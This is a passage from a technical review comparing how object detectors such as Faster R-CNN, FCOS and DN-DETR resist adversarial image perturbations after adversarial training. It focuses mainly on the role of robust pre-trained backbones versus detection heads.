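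| Standard ResNet-50 | DN-DETR | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | Faster R-CNN | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | FCOS | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | DN-DETR | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

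With the same backbone, the three designs are within 2.5 points of each other under the classification attack. Changing the backbone makes a much larger difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the detection head may not be a critical factor for robustness when the backbone is adversarially pre-trained.

The designs differ more in how much clean accuracy they lose. Without adversarial training, all three score between 60.9 and 62.2 with a ResNet-50. Adversarial training from a standard backbone lowers the score by 17.1 points for DN-DETR, 21.0 for Faster R-CNN and 25.3 for FCOS. Starting from the robust ResNet-50 reduces these losses to 12.8, 12.9 and 14.3 points, which removes most of the difference between designs.

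Li and colleagues give no scores for undefended detectors with ConvNeXt-T, so the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is unknown for that backbone. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T detectors score 6.8 to 9.9 points below the undefended ResNet-50 detectors on clean images. The true drop is probably larger, since an undefended detector with the newer backbone should beat one with ResNet-50.

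Some differences between the heads remain because Li and colleagues kept most of each detector's default settings. With ConvNeXt-T, the head has 17.7 million parameters in Faster R-CNN, 20.2 million in DN-DETR and 8.2 million in FCOS. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares two authors with the backbone study, reports that this kind of training takes 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 32 for DN-DETR and 26 for FCOS on eight graphics cards.

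### The worst attack for each detector

An attacker who knows the detector can try all three attacks and use the one that works best. The lowest of the three attacked scores is therefore a better measure of robustness than the score under any single attack. Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scores 25.5, 40.5 and 29.3, and the lowest is 25.5, under the classification attack. For FCOS and DN-DETR, the combined attack is slightly more damaging than the classification attack and lowers the scores to 24.0 and 27.4.

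Li and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-T with a different adversarial pre-training that had made it less robust as a classifier. This adds a fourth backbone to the calculation.

| Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T, weaker pre-training | 29.8 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T, stronger pre-training | 32.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 |

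DN-DETR leads by 1.9 points with the robust ResNet-50, but Faster R-CNN leads with the other three backbones, and DN-DETR comes last with the weaker ConvNeXt-T. A comparison using only one backbone could therefore favor either transformers or region proposals, depending on which backbone it used.

Dividing each detector's worst score by its clean score doesn't give a consistent ranking either. DN-DETR keeps a larger share of its clean AP50 than the other detectors do with two backbones (56 percent with the robust ResNet-50 and 59 percent with the stronger ConvNeXt-T), but a smaller share than they do with the other two.

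Faster R-CNN leads FCOS more consistently, by 1.5 to 2.0 points with every backbone. But it also scores higher on clean images, and with the two ConvNeXt-T backbones its clean lead is 1.5 and 1.6 points, nearly as large as its lead under attack. At least with these backbones, Faster R-CNN seems to have a slightly higher AP50 in general, and adversarial training preserves that advantage.

It is hard to tell how much of these gaps is chance, because Li and colleagues report one score per detector and no spread over repeated training runs. In another of their experiments, the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC under the classification attack fell from 32.2 to 31.2 when they doubled the training schedule. A longer schedule would be expected to raise the score, so this drop gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary by chance, and a gap of one or two points between designs is weak evidence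 that one is more robust.

The worst-case figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each comes from a single attack applied to all 5,000 images. Choosing the most damaging attack for each image would probably lower every score, possibly by different amounts for the three designs.

The combined attack raises both the class loss and the box loss, but it does less damage to Faster R-CNN than the classification attack. With the robust ResNet-50, it lowers AP50 by 3.8 points less, apparently because the gradients of the two losses partly conflict. AP50 also misses some of the combined attack's damage, because the boxes it displaces are often still close enough to count as correct.

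### Box accuracy under the regression attack

For the 200-pixel-wide car, AP50 allows a correctly sized box to be shifted sideways by up to 66 pixels, while AP75 allows only 28. A regression attack that shifts every box by 40 pixels would therefore leave AP50 unchanged but severely reduce AP75.

The next table shows what the regression attack does to AP75 after adversarial training.

| Backbone | Detector | Clean AP75 | AP75 under regression attack | Share lost |
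|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 12.7 | 50% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | FCOS | 23.7 | 20.6 | 13% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | DN-DETR | 29.9 | 22.7 | 24% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 31.6 | 17.0 | 46% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | FCOS | 32.4 | 28.0 | 14% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | DN-DETR | 33.4 | 25.0 | 25% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | Faster R-CNN | 36.6 | 20.8 | 43% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | FCOS | 37.7 | 32.2 | 15% |
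| Robust ConvNeXt-T | DN-DETR | 36.1 | 28.2 | 22% |

Faster R-CNN loses almost half of its accurate boxes by this measure, while FCOS loses about a seventh. The gap between them under attack is 11.0 points with the robust ResNet-50 and 11.4 with ConvNeXt-T. This order is the same with all three backbones, unlike the order in worst-case AP50, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even without repeated runs. Li and colleagues publish these figures but do not discuss them, and they conclude from AP50 that the designs reach similar accuracy under attack.

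One possible cause is that Faster R-CNN adjusts each box twice, so a regression attack may raise two box losses. If the attack displaces a proposal by 40 pixels, the second stage has to correct that error while it is under attack too. The second stage corrects rough proposals well on clean images, but it may not do so when a perturbation targets it directly.

The box losses are another possible explanation. Faster R-CNN's loss measures the error in each coordinate separately, FCOS's measures overlap with the true box, and DN-DETR's combines both. FCOS loses the smallest share of its AP75 and Faster R-CNN the largest, with DN-DETR in between. Adversarial training with an overlap loss may protect the overlap that AP75 measures. But the test attack uses the same loss, which should also give it a more direct way to reduce overlap, so training with an overlap loss could either help or hurt robustness.

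Nobody seems to have tested either explanation. Retraining Faster R-CNN with FCOS's box loss, while keeping everything else the same, would distinguish between them. If AP75 still fell by almost half, the double adjustment would be the more likely cause.

These differences also affect the worst-case comparison. The table below gives the same calculation for the two main robust backbones using AP75 and COCO's main metric, AP.

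| Backbone | Metric | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | AP50 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | AP | 14.8 | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | AP75 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | AP50 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | AP | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | AP75 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 18.7 |

With ConvNeXt-T, Faster R-CNN ranks first on AP50 and last on AP75, while FCOS ranks last on AP50 and first on AP75. The three designs are within 0.3 points of each other on AP. The combined attack reduces AP75 the most for every detector. It displaces boxes and damages classification at the same time, and AP75, with its strict overlap threshold, is sensitive to both.

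The regression attack alone never produces the worst case, because it leaves most objects detected and correctly labelled. Its results matter mainly for applications that depend on where an object's edges are. There, FCOS has a clear advantage over Faster R-CNN against an attacker who only shifts boxes, but little against one who can also attack the classification.

### Large and small objects

In COCO, an object is small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 by 96. The following AP values are for the robust ResNet-50, first on clean images and then under the classification attack.

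| Object size | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15.0 → 5.6 | 16.4 → 6.4 | 12.5 → 5.3 |
| Medium | 32.4 → 14.9 | 33.2 → 16.0 | 34.1 → 17.7 |
| Large | 40.7 → 22.2 | 40.8 → 22.4 | 49.6 → 26.7 |

DN-DETR performs best of the three on large objects under all three attacks and with both robust backbones. But its lead is at least as large on clean images. Under the classification attack, each detector keeps 54 or 55 percent of its clean AP on large objects. Li and colleagues observe the same pattern more generally and conclude that a detector's robustness for a given object size depends on its clean accuracy for that size.

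They suggest that DN-DETR's strength on large objects comes from using a single feature map. Faster R-CNN and FCOS use a feature pyramid, which includes finer maps for small objects. On DN-DETR's coarse map, a small object covers about one cell. One-to-one matching doesn't require a single map, since other DETR-style detectors use several scales. Adding finer maps might remove DN-DETR's weakness on small objects, along with some of its lead on large ones. The three detectors in the matched test therefore differ in their feature maps as well as in how they assign targets.

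All three detectors do badly on small objects under attack. Faster R-CNN and FCOS keep less than 40 percent of their clean AP on them. Li and colleagues think that detector parts designed for small objects, such as the feature pyramid, stop working properly under attack. DN-DETR has no pyramid and keeps 42 percent, which fits this explanation, but its clean score is so low that the difference amounts to very little AP. Small objects also have fewer pixels, so a detector has less evidence to use when an attack changes all of them.

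The overall ranking therefore depends on the dataset. FCOS leads slightly on small objects, scoring 6.4 compared with 5.6 for Faster R-CNN and 5.3 for DN-DETR. FCOS might come first on a dataset of distant pedestrians, whereas DN-DETR would have the advantage on close-up photographs.

### Missed objects and false alarms

The three designs are most alike in their errors under the classification attack, which are mainly missed objects and false detections on background. Li and colleagues obtained this breakdown with COCO's analysis tool, which ignores one more kind of error at each step and measures how much the precision curve improves. It first ignores poorly placed boxes, then confusion between similar classes, such as a car labelled as a bus, then confusion between any two classes, and finally detections on background. The remaining gap to a perfect score comes from missed objects.

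The three heads make similar errors, which suggests a common cause, possibly damage to the backbone features they all need to tell objects from background. If the heads were the main source of weakness, their errors might differ more, since DN-DETR can output far fewer false objects than FCOS.

The attack itself could also cause this similarity, since raising a class loss that includes background pushes any detector towards these two errors. Li and colleagues did not publish an error breakdown for the regression attack. Based on the AP75 results, poorly placed boxes would probably make up a much larger share of errors under that attack, especially for Faster R-CNN.

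### What the matched test leaves out

FCOS is the only single-stage detector in the matched test. Li and colleagues chose it because it is modern and simple, but it has no anchors and no objectness score, so its results may not apply to SSD or YOLO. In the KITTI comparison in *LipSSD*, undefended FCOS resisted every attack better than undefended SSD, so older single-stage detectors may be less robust than the FCOS results suggest.

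*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* reports the nearest available figures for SSD on COCO. After class-weighted adversarial training, an SSD with a standard VGG-16 backbone scored 23.7 on clean images, 14.2 under the classification attack and 9.2 under the combined attack. These scores are far below those of FCOS, but the attacks had twice the budget and the images were only 300 by 300 pixels. The undefended SSD also scored only 45.1 on clean images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how its anchors affect robustness.

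YOLO is missing because its models have custom backbones and no adversarially pre-trained versions of these are available, according to Li, Zhu and colleagues, who used the same three detectors. Producing one would require adversarial training on all of ImageNet. They expect their method would benefit YOLO if such a backbone existed, but have not tested this. A fair test would also need an objectness attack, because attacks on the class and box losses alone barely affected YOLOv4.

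Each detector in the matched test faces an attack on its own loss. This could favour Faster R-CNN, which samples anchors at random, and DN-DETR, whose pairings change. Li and colleagues describe attacks on a class loss and a box loss, but do not say whether these include FCOS's centre-ness loss or the RPN's objectness loss. If they do not, a stronger attack might exist for FCOS or Faster R-CNN.

An attack with the same goal for all designs would reduce this problem. For example, it could lower the score of every final box that overlaps a true object and has the right class. The attack would still have to pass through different heads.

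### SSD and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC

Li and colleagues also compared SSD with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with twice the budget (ε = 8). They used ordinary adversarial training, Zhang and Wang's method, and class-weighted training. The table gives AP50.

| Detector | Backbone pre-training | Adversarial training | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
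| SSD | Standard | Ordinary | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD | Standard | Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | Standard | Class-weighted | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD | Adversarial | Ordinary | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |
| SSD | Adversarial | Zhang and Wang | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| SSD | Adversarial | Class-weighted | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | Ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
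| Faster R-CNN | Standard | Zhang and Wang | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | Class-weighted | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Ordinary | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Zhang and Wang | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Class-weighted | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

With standard pre-training, SSD has a slightly better worst case than Faster R-CNN under all three forms of training, but with adversarial pre-training, Faster R-CNN is ahead by 5.7 to 7.5 points. After ordinary adversarial training, the new backbone and its training settings add 13.2 points to Faster R-CNN's score under the classification attack, but only 4.5 to SSD's.

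Faster R-CNN's larger gain from a robust backbone may come from its higher image resolution rather than its two-stage design. Its images had almost seven times as many pixels as SSD's, and Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to this difference. Resolution can't be sufficient by itself, because Faster R-CNN had the same advantage with standard pre-training and was no more robust than SSD. Higher resolution may help only once the backbone extracts features that survive the attack.

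The COCO results support the view that SSD's single stage is not the obstacle. With equal image sizes, the robust ResNet-50 raised the single-stage FCOS by 7.5 points under the classification attack and the two-stage Faster R-CNN by 6.9.

SSD's backbone may also differ between the rows. Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 for the adversarially pre-trained detectors but do not name the backbone of the earlier SSDs. It was probably VGG-16, the usual choice for SSD. Their undefended SSD scored 76.2 on clean images, close to the 75.2 that *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* reports for VGG-16 and well below its 80.6 for ResNet-50. In that paper, replacing VGG-16 with a standard ResNet-50 raised the class-weighted SSD from 22.4 to 24.4 under a ten-step classification attack, and from 19.9 to 25.0 under the combined attack. Some of SSD's 4.5-point gain could therefore come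 from the backbone, so adversarial pre-training may have helped it even less than the table suggests.

The training schedules also differed, with 240 epochs for SSD and 24 for Faster R-CNN. So did the batch sizes.

Class-weighted training most clearly helps SSD with the robust backbone, adding 2.5 points under the classification attack, but adds nothing for Faster R-CNN. The method's inventors expected little effect on PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes, and found a clearer advantage on COCO. Li and colleagues' COCO comparison used only ordinary adversarial training, so it does not show whether class weighting would help one design more than another on that dataset.

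The average also hides large differences between classes. The class-weighted SSD in the original paper scored 19.9 on average under the combined attack, but 43.5 for cars, 8.7 for cats and 3.3 for cows. These gaps are many times larger than those between designs in the matched test, so a detector with a better average could easily be worse for the one class an application needs.

### An earlier test with YOLOv3

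In 2022, before the backbone study appeared, Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University applied one kind of adversarial training to both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*. They trained the detectors on PASCAL VOC images that they had attacked in advance, using four attacks from the TOG suite at budgets of 8, 16 and 32. The attacks make objects vanish, fabricate objects, change labels or cause any error at all.

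Their first method added the attacked images to the clean ones and improved YOLOv3's mean average precision on attacked images by up to 17 points. The second replaced clean images at random with versions attacked on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or SSD. With this method, YOLOv3 gained more than 25 points in some cases and Faster R-CNN about 10 to 15. YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller network, gained only 1 to 2 points from the first method. The group attributed this small gain to YOLOv3-tiny's limited capacity.

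YOLOv3's larger gain is not evidence that single-stage detectors respond better to adversarial training. Canady and colleagues trained YOLOv3 from scratch, and it scored only about 45 on clean images. Their Faster R-CNN models started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet and COCO and scored 60 to 70. The backbones and training software also differed.

The test attacks were also much weaker than those in the matched comparison. Canady and colleagues computed the altered test images in advance on other copies of the detectors, so the attacks never used the gradients of the newly trained models. The training images were also a fixed set, which may explain the unusual result that Faster R-CNN did as well or better on clean images after training. Training on a fixed set can work much like ordinary data augmentation, which often improves clean accuracy without protecting against an attacker who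 has access to the finished detector.

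## How much of the robustness comes from the backbone?

In the matched COCO test, changing the backbone affected AP50 under attack far more than changing the detector design. The best detectors in that test started with already robust backbones, and Li and colleagues designed their training recipe to preserve that robustness. If a detector gets most of its robustness from its backbone, the choice between region proposals, dense prediction and one-to-one matching matters less.

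### The recipe

Li and colleagues attach an ordinary detection head to a backbone adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet, leave the detector's structure unchanged, and train the whole network with free adversarial training.

The optimizer is AdamW, which adapts the update size for each weight. The backbone's learning rate, which scales its weight updates, is a tenth of the head's because large updates could erase the robustness the backbone starts with. The head needs large updates because it has not yet learned to detect anything.

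### Free adversarial training, line by line

Free adversarial training saves time by using every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. For a batch of images x with true boxes and labels y, it works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run the detector on x + δ.
2. Compute the detection loss against y. In one backward pass, compute its gradient g_θ with respect to the weights and its gradient g_x with respect to the pixels.
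3. Use g_θ to update the weights so that the loss falls.
4. Use g_x to update the perturbation so that the loss rises: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g_x), −ε, +ε).
5. Return to step 1 with the same images until the batch has had m passes, then load the next batch.

Li and colleagues use m = 4. Suppose a red value in the street photograph is 120, δ starts at zero, ε is 4 and the step size α is 2. The first pass uses 120. The gradient is positive in that pass and the next, so the second pass uses 122 and the third 124. By then the weights have changed twice, and the gradient for this pixel may have become negative, which would bring the value back to 122 for the fourth pass. Each perturbation is therefore computed on a slightly older version of the detector than the one that trains on it.

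The perturbation is also weaker than one from ten full steps against fixed weights. In this example, the first pass uses a clean image and the last follows only three perturbation updates. But training needs much less computation, because four weight updates take four backward passes, compared with 44 when each update has its own ten-step attack.

In the PASCAL VOC test of Faster R-CNN, training with a weaker attack instead of the full ten steps lowered AP50 under the classification attack by only 0.2 points, but both detectors started with a robust backbone. A weak training attack may be enough to preserve existing robustness, but a detector that starts with a standard backbone has to acquire robustness during training and might benefit more from the full ten steps.

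### What happens to a robust backbone during training

The same detector had reached only 19.0 under this attack when trained from a standard backbone. Li and colleagues varied how much the robust backbone could change during detector training. The next table gives AP50 under the classification attack on PASCAL VOC.

| Backbone learning rate | Optimizer | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the head's | AdamW | 21.2 |
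| Same as the head's | SGD | 29.0 |
| Zero (frozen backbone) | AdamW | 30.0 |
| A tenth of the head's | AdamW | 32.2 |

With a frozen backbone, the detector reached 93 percent of the best score. The backbone had never been trained on detection, so its robustness as a classifier carried over to the new task almost unchanged. Slow training of the backbone added the remaining 2.2 points.

At the full learning rate with AdamW, the detector lost most of the advantage of its robust start, even though every training step used adversarial images. Adversarial training on a detection dataset can therefore erase robustness a model already has. The size of the loss depends on the optimizer. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older method that applies one learning rate to all weights, the detector still scored 29.0. The two optimizers' learning rates aren't directly comparable, so a "full" rate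 may move the weights much further with AdamW than with SGD.

Li and colleagues trained a detector with a standard backbone for longer to test whether it only needed more time to become robust, but its robustness levelled off below the score that a robust backbone gives. Extra training did not help the detector with the robust backbone either.

A shortage of training data is a likely reason for this ceiling. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, while the usual PASCAL VOC training set has about 16,000. Adversarial training generally needs more data than ordinary training, and a longer schedule only repeats the same images. COCO has about 118,000 training images, and there the robust ResNet-50 improved Faster R-CNN by 6.9 points, about half the gain on PASCAL VOC. The perturbation budget was also smaller on COCO, so the difference may not come from the data alone.

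### Robust backbones without adversarial detector training

Using a robust backbone and then training the detector on clean images would take even less compute. Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *FROD* with RetinaNet, a single-stage detector with anchors and a feature pyramid. They replaced its standard ResNet-50 with a robust one and kept the usual training settings, which retrain three of the backbone's four blocks and freeze its batch normalization. Clean training removed almost all of the robustness. On PASCAL VOC, AP50 under a ten-step classification attack at ε = 8 was 0.4, compared with 0.01 for the standard backbone.

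Two changes restored much of the robustness without extra computation. Retraining at most one block protected the robust weights, although accuracy on clean images fell as more blocks stayed frozen. Updating the batch normalization statistics also helped, because the original ones come from ImageNet and fit the detection images poorly. The update raised the score under attack from 10.2 to 20.3 and clean AP50 from 64.1 to 67.1.

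Awais and colleagues then added a short period of adversarial training. The detector trains on clean images for 30 of its 50 epochs and on images from a single-step attack for the rest, which takes about 1.9 times as long as ordinary training. An additional loss term penalizes the backbone for moving away from its original features:

L_imi = Σ_l ‖ f_l(x) − f′_l(x) ‖

Here f_l(x) is the output of block l in the backbone being trained, and f′_l(x) is the output of the same block in a frozen copy of the original. Scores barely changed when Awais and colleagues raised the weight of this term from 0.1 to 1, so it is unclear how much the term contributes.

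They also applied the method to Faster R-CNN. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC.

| Detector | Adversarial training of the detector | Clean | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | None | 67.1 | 20.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 69.6 | 16.9 |
| RetinaNet | Single-step, from epoch 30 | 64.8 | 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Single-step, from epoch 30 | 66.9 | 25.0 |

RetinaNet leads under attack by 3.3 points without adversarial training, but the two designs differ by only 0.2 points after the short adversarial phase. This independently supports Li and colleagues' finding that designs with the same robust backbone reach similar AP50 under a classification attack. RetinaNet is a single-stage detector with anchors, a type their matched test did not include.

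The result also shows that the head needs some adversarial training. Faster R-CNN scored 16.9 with a mostly frozen backbone and a head trained only on clean images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a fully frozen backbone with an adversarially trained head scored 30.0. The two studies used different training settings and attacks, so the 13-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much adversarially training the head adds. Within *FROD*, the short adversarial phase added 8.1 points to Faster R-CNN and 5.0 to RetinaNet.

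The pre-training may also affect which training attack works best. RetinaNet scored 25.2 when trained with single-step attacks on the class loss, compared with 21.6 for attacks on the box loss and 21.2 for attacks on both. Awais and colleagues suggest this is because the backbone had already trained on attacks against classification.

The comparison with earlier defences is less reliable. It labels every detector RetinaNet, but its scores of 75.2 for an undefended detector on clean images and 22.4 for a class-weighted one under attack match those that *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* reports for an SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. The advantage over earlier methods may therefore come partly from a different detector and a newer backbone.

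### Better pre-training of the same backbone

If detectors inherit robustness from their backbone, a more robust version of the same backbone should improve every design. Li and colleagues tested this with two adversarially pre-trained versions of ConvNeXt-T, which kept 44.4 and 48.8 percent accuracy under attack as ImageNet classifiers. Both have the same architecture, so the comparison isolates the quality of the pre-training.

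The better version raised the lowest AP50 across the three attacks by 2.6 points for Faster R-CNN, 2.2 for FCOS and 3.3 for DN-DETR. These gains are roughly half to three quarters of its 4.4-point gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet. All three detectors improved even though the pre-training involved no boxes, proposals or queries.

This makes a classifier's robust accuracy a useful guide when choosing a backbone, but two versions of one network are too few to establish a general rule. Pre-training rewards a classifier for identifying what an image shows, but not for preserving the exact position of an object's edges. Two backbones with equal robust accuracy could therefore differ in how accurately they allow a detector to place boxes.

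### Comparing the backbone's effect with the head's

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the detection head. The table compares the two effects in their COCO results, in points. The middle column gives the largest gap between any two designs with the same backbone, as a range across the three main backbones. The last column gives the gain from replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the robust ConvNeXt-T, as a range across the three designs.

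| Measure | Gap between designs | Gain from the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| AP50, worst of the three attacks | 2.0 to 3.4 | 13.4 to 13.8 |
| AP75, regression attack | 10.0 to 11.4 | 5.5 to 11.6 |

For AP50, the backbone's effect is about four to seven times as large, and it is nearly the same for all three designs. This strongly supports their conclusion for detectors that only need to find and name objects.

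The conclusion doesn't hold for box accuracy under the regression attack, where the detector's design matters about as much as the backbone. FCOS with the standard ResNet-50 keeps an AP75 of 20.6, almost the same as the 20.8 of Faster R-CNN with the robust ConvNeXt-T. Replacing Faster R-CNN with FCOS protects box accuracy against this attack about as much as adversarial pre-training and a newer backbone do together.

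The comparison also depends on which options were tested. The backbones range from one with no robustness to one of the best available, while all three heads are standard designs not developed for robustness. If a developer has already chosen a robust ConvNeXt-T, the choice of pre-training and the choice of head matter about equally. Moving from the weaker to the stronger pre-training adds 2.2 to 3.3 points, and the gap between heads is 2.0 to 2.2 points.

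A newer study from the same research group, *PBCAT*, gives a stronger reason for doubt. Li and colleagues tested all three designs against attacks that hide a person with a patch or specially designed clothing. These attacks change only part of the image, but they can change each pixel there by more than the COCO test allowed. The table shows each detector's AP50 for detecting people. All had a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained with the original recipe.

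| Detector | Patch | Repeating texture on clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The gap between the best and worst designs is at least 30 points under each attack, about ten times the largest gap in worst-case AP50 on COCO. Detectors with a robust backbone and the same training recipe can therefore differ widely in robustness when the attack is not the one used in training.

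These differences probably don't reflect the heads alone. Each clothing pattern was optimized separately, and the optimization may have worked better against some detectors than others. The test also used only 130 rendered scenes. After a form of adversarial training that included patches, DN-DETR's score under the camouflage attack rose from 0.1 to 56.8, about the same as Faster R-CNN's 56.4, so the low score isn't a fixed limit of its design. The effect of a detector's design can therefore depend strongly on the attack used in training, even with the same backbone.

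### Moving computation into the backbone

Li and colleagues also redesigned detectors based on their conclusion. They moved computation from the head to the backbone, where they believed it improves robustness more. This raised AP50 under attack by about one to two points.

The gain is in the expected direction, but it is too small to distinguish from chance without repeated training runs. The better ConvNeXt-T pre-training produced a larger gain without changing the architecture.

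A redesigned backbone needs adversarial training on ImageNet before detector training can begin, unless a robust version already exists. A smaller head needs no such preparation, so a developer can easily shrink the head but may not be able to use the saved computation for a larger backbone.

### Why early layers might matter more

Li and colleagues attribute the backbone's importance to error amplification. A perturbation starts as a change of a few brightness levels per pixel. The first layer turns it into a change in the features, which each later layer can enlarge. By the time it reaches the detection head, the change may be too large for the head to correct.

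The Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, makes this argument more precise. As *LipSSD* explains, the constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants:

Lip(f_n ∘ … ∘ f_1) ≤ l_1 · l_2 · … · l_n

If each of ten layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the stack can enlarge it by a factor of up to 58. Reducing every factor to 1 keeps the change from growing.

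However, halving the factor of a layer in the head lowers this bound exactly as much as halving that of a layer in the backbone, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. Amplification alone therefore explains why the backbone matters more only if the backbone contributes more or larger factors, which is plausible for a network with 50 layers. The backbone also matters more because the head depends on it for information about the image. If an attack makes the backbone produce the features of empty road where there is a car, the head cannot recover the car, however robust it is.

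Li and colleagues tested the importance of early layers in an image classifier. Its accuracy under attack was 38.56 percent when the shallow layers were robust, but only 9.88 percent when the deep layers were robust instead. Robust deep layers evidently could not make up for vulnerable layers before them.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about detectors, because a classifier has no proposals, anchors or queries and doesn't predict boxes. Its division into shallow and deep layers also doesn't match a detector's division into backbone and head. Many detection heads receive features from several depths of the backbone through a feature pyramid, so a disturbance can reach them by several routes.

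The *FROD* experiments suggest that robust early layers are not enough in a detector. Awais and colleagues started from the usual settings, which freeze the first backbone block and retrain the last three. RetinaNet therefore kept a robust first block, yet its AP50 under attack was 0.4. Its batch normalization was also frozen, which may explain part of the failure, but the later blocks clearly have to stay robust too.

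A direct test would compare two copies of the same detector. One would combine a frozen robust backbone with a head trained on clean images, and the other would combine a frozen standard backbone with an adversarially trained head. If error amplification explains the results, the first copy should be far more robust than the second.

### Transformer backbones, larger models and robust heads

All the backbones in Li and colleagues' COCO comparison are convolutional, including those of DN-DETR, so it is unknown whether an adversarially pre-trained transformer backbone would help all three designs equally. Undefended detectors with transformer backbones failed under Yahn and colleagues' attacks, but that doesn't rule out a benefit from adversarial pre-training. Undefended detectors with ResNet-50 also failed, and adversarial pre-training considerably improved detectors with that backbone.

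ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are small by current standards. A larger backbone may lose less of its robustness while learning detection, which would allow a higher learning rate. A larger head might also benefit more from adversarial training than the standard heads did. Scaling up each part separately would show whether the backbone is still the better place to add computation.

Robust heads are the most important omission, because comparing standard heads can't show how much a better one would add. *LipSSD* comes closest to filling this gap. It limits the Lipschitz constant of both SSD's backbone and its classification branch, and with adversarial training it resisted mislabelling attacks much better than an ordinary SSD. Its orthogonal layers can't use existing pre-trained weights, so it did this without the robust pre-trained backbone that Li and colleagues' recipe depends on. Adversarial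 pre-training is therefore one way to make a detector robust, but not a requirement, at least against the attacks in that study.

*LipSSD* constrains the backbone and head together, so its results do not show how much the head contributes. The constraints would also be difficult to apply to the other designs. According to *LipSSD*, limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is still an open problem, which rules out DETR for now, and Faster R-CNN's proposals and region pooling are harder to control than SSD's convolutions. An SSD with a constrained head and an adversarially pre-trained backbone would be easier to build, and would show whether the two kinds of robustness add up or whether a robust backbone leaves little for the head to improve.

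## Does the robustness hold against attacks the detector was not trained on?

An attacker can use an attack that the detector was not trained against. They may compute the perturbation on a different detector, aim for a different kind of error, or put a printed patch on one object instead of slightly changing every pixel. Adversarial training sometimes protects against such attacks. For example, the SSDs in *LipSSD* also resisted fabrication and mislabelling attacks that they had not been trained on. But DN-DETR, trained against faint changes to the whole image, still had an AP50 of almost zero for people in specially designed clothing.

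### Perturbations borrowed from another detector

Attackers without access to a detector often compute a perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target. Li, Chen and Hu tested how well such attacks transfer between six adversarially trained detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, each with either a robust ResNet-50 or a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone. They computed perturbations on each detector and tested them on the others. The table gives AP50 for two of the six targets.

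| Detector under attack | Clean | Its own perturbations | Same backbone, other head | Other backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 and 34.0 | 35.3 to 35.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (from FCOS) | 41.0 to 42.6 |

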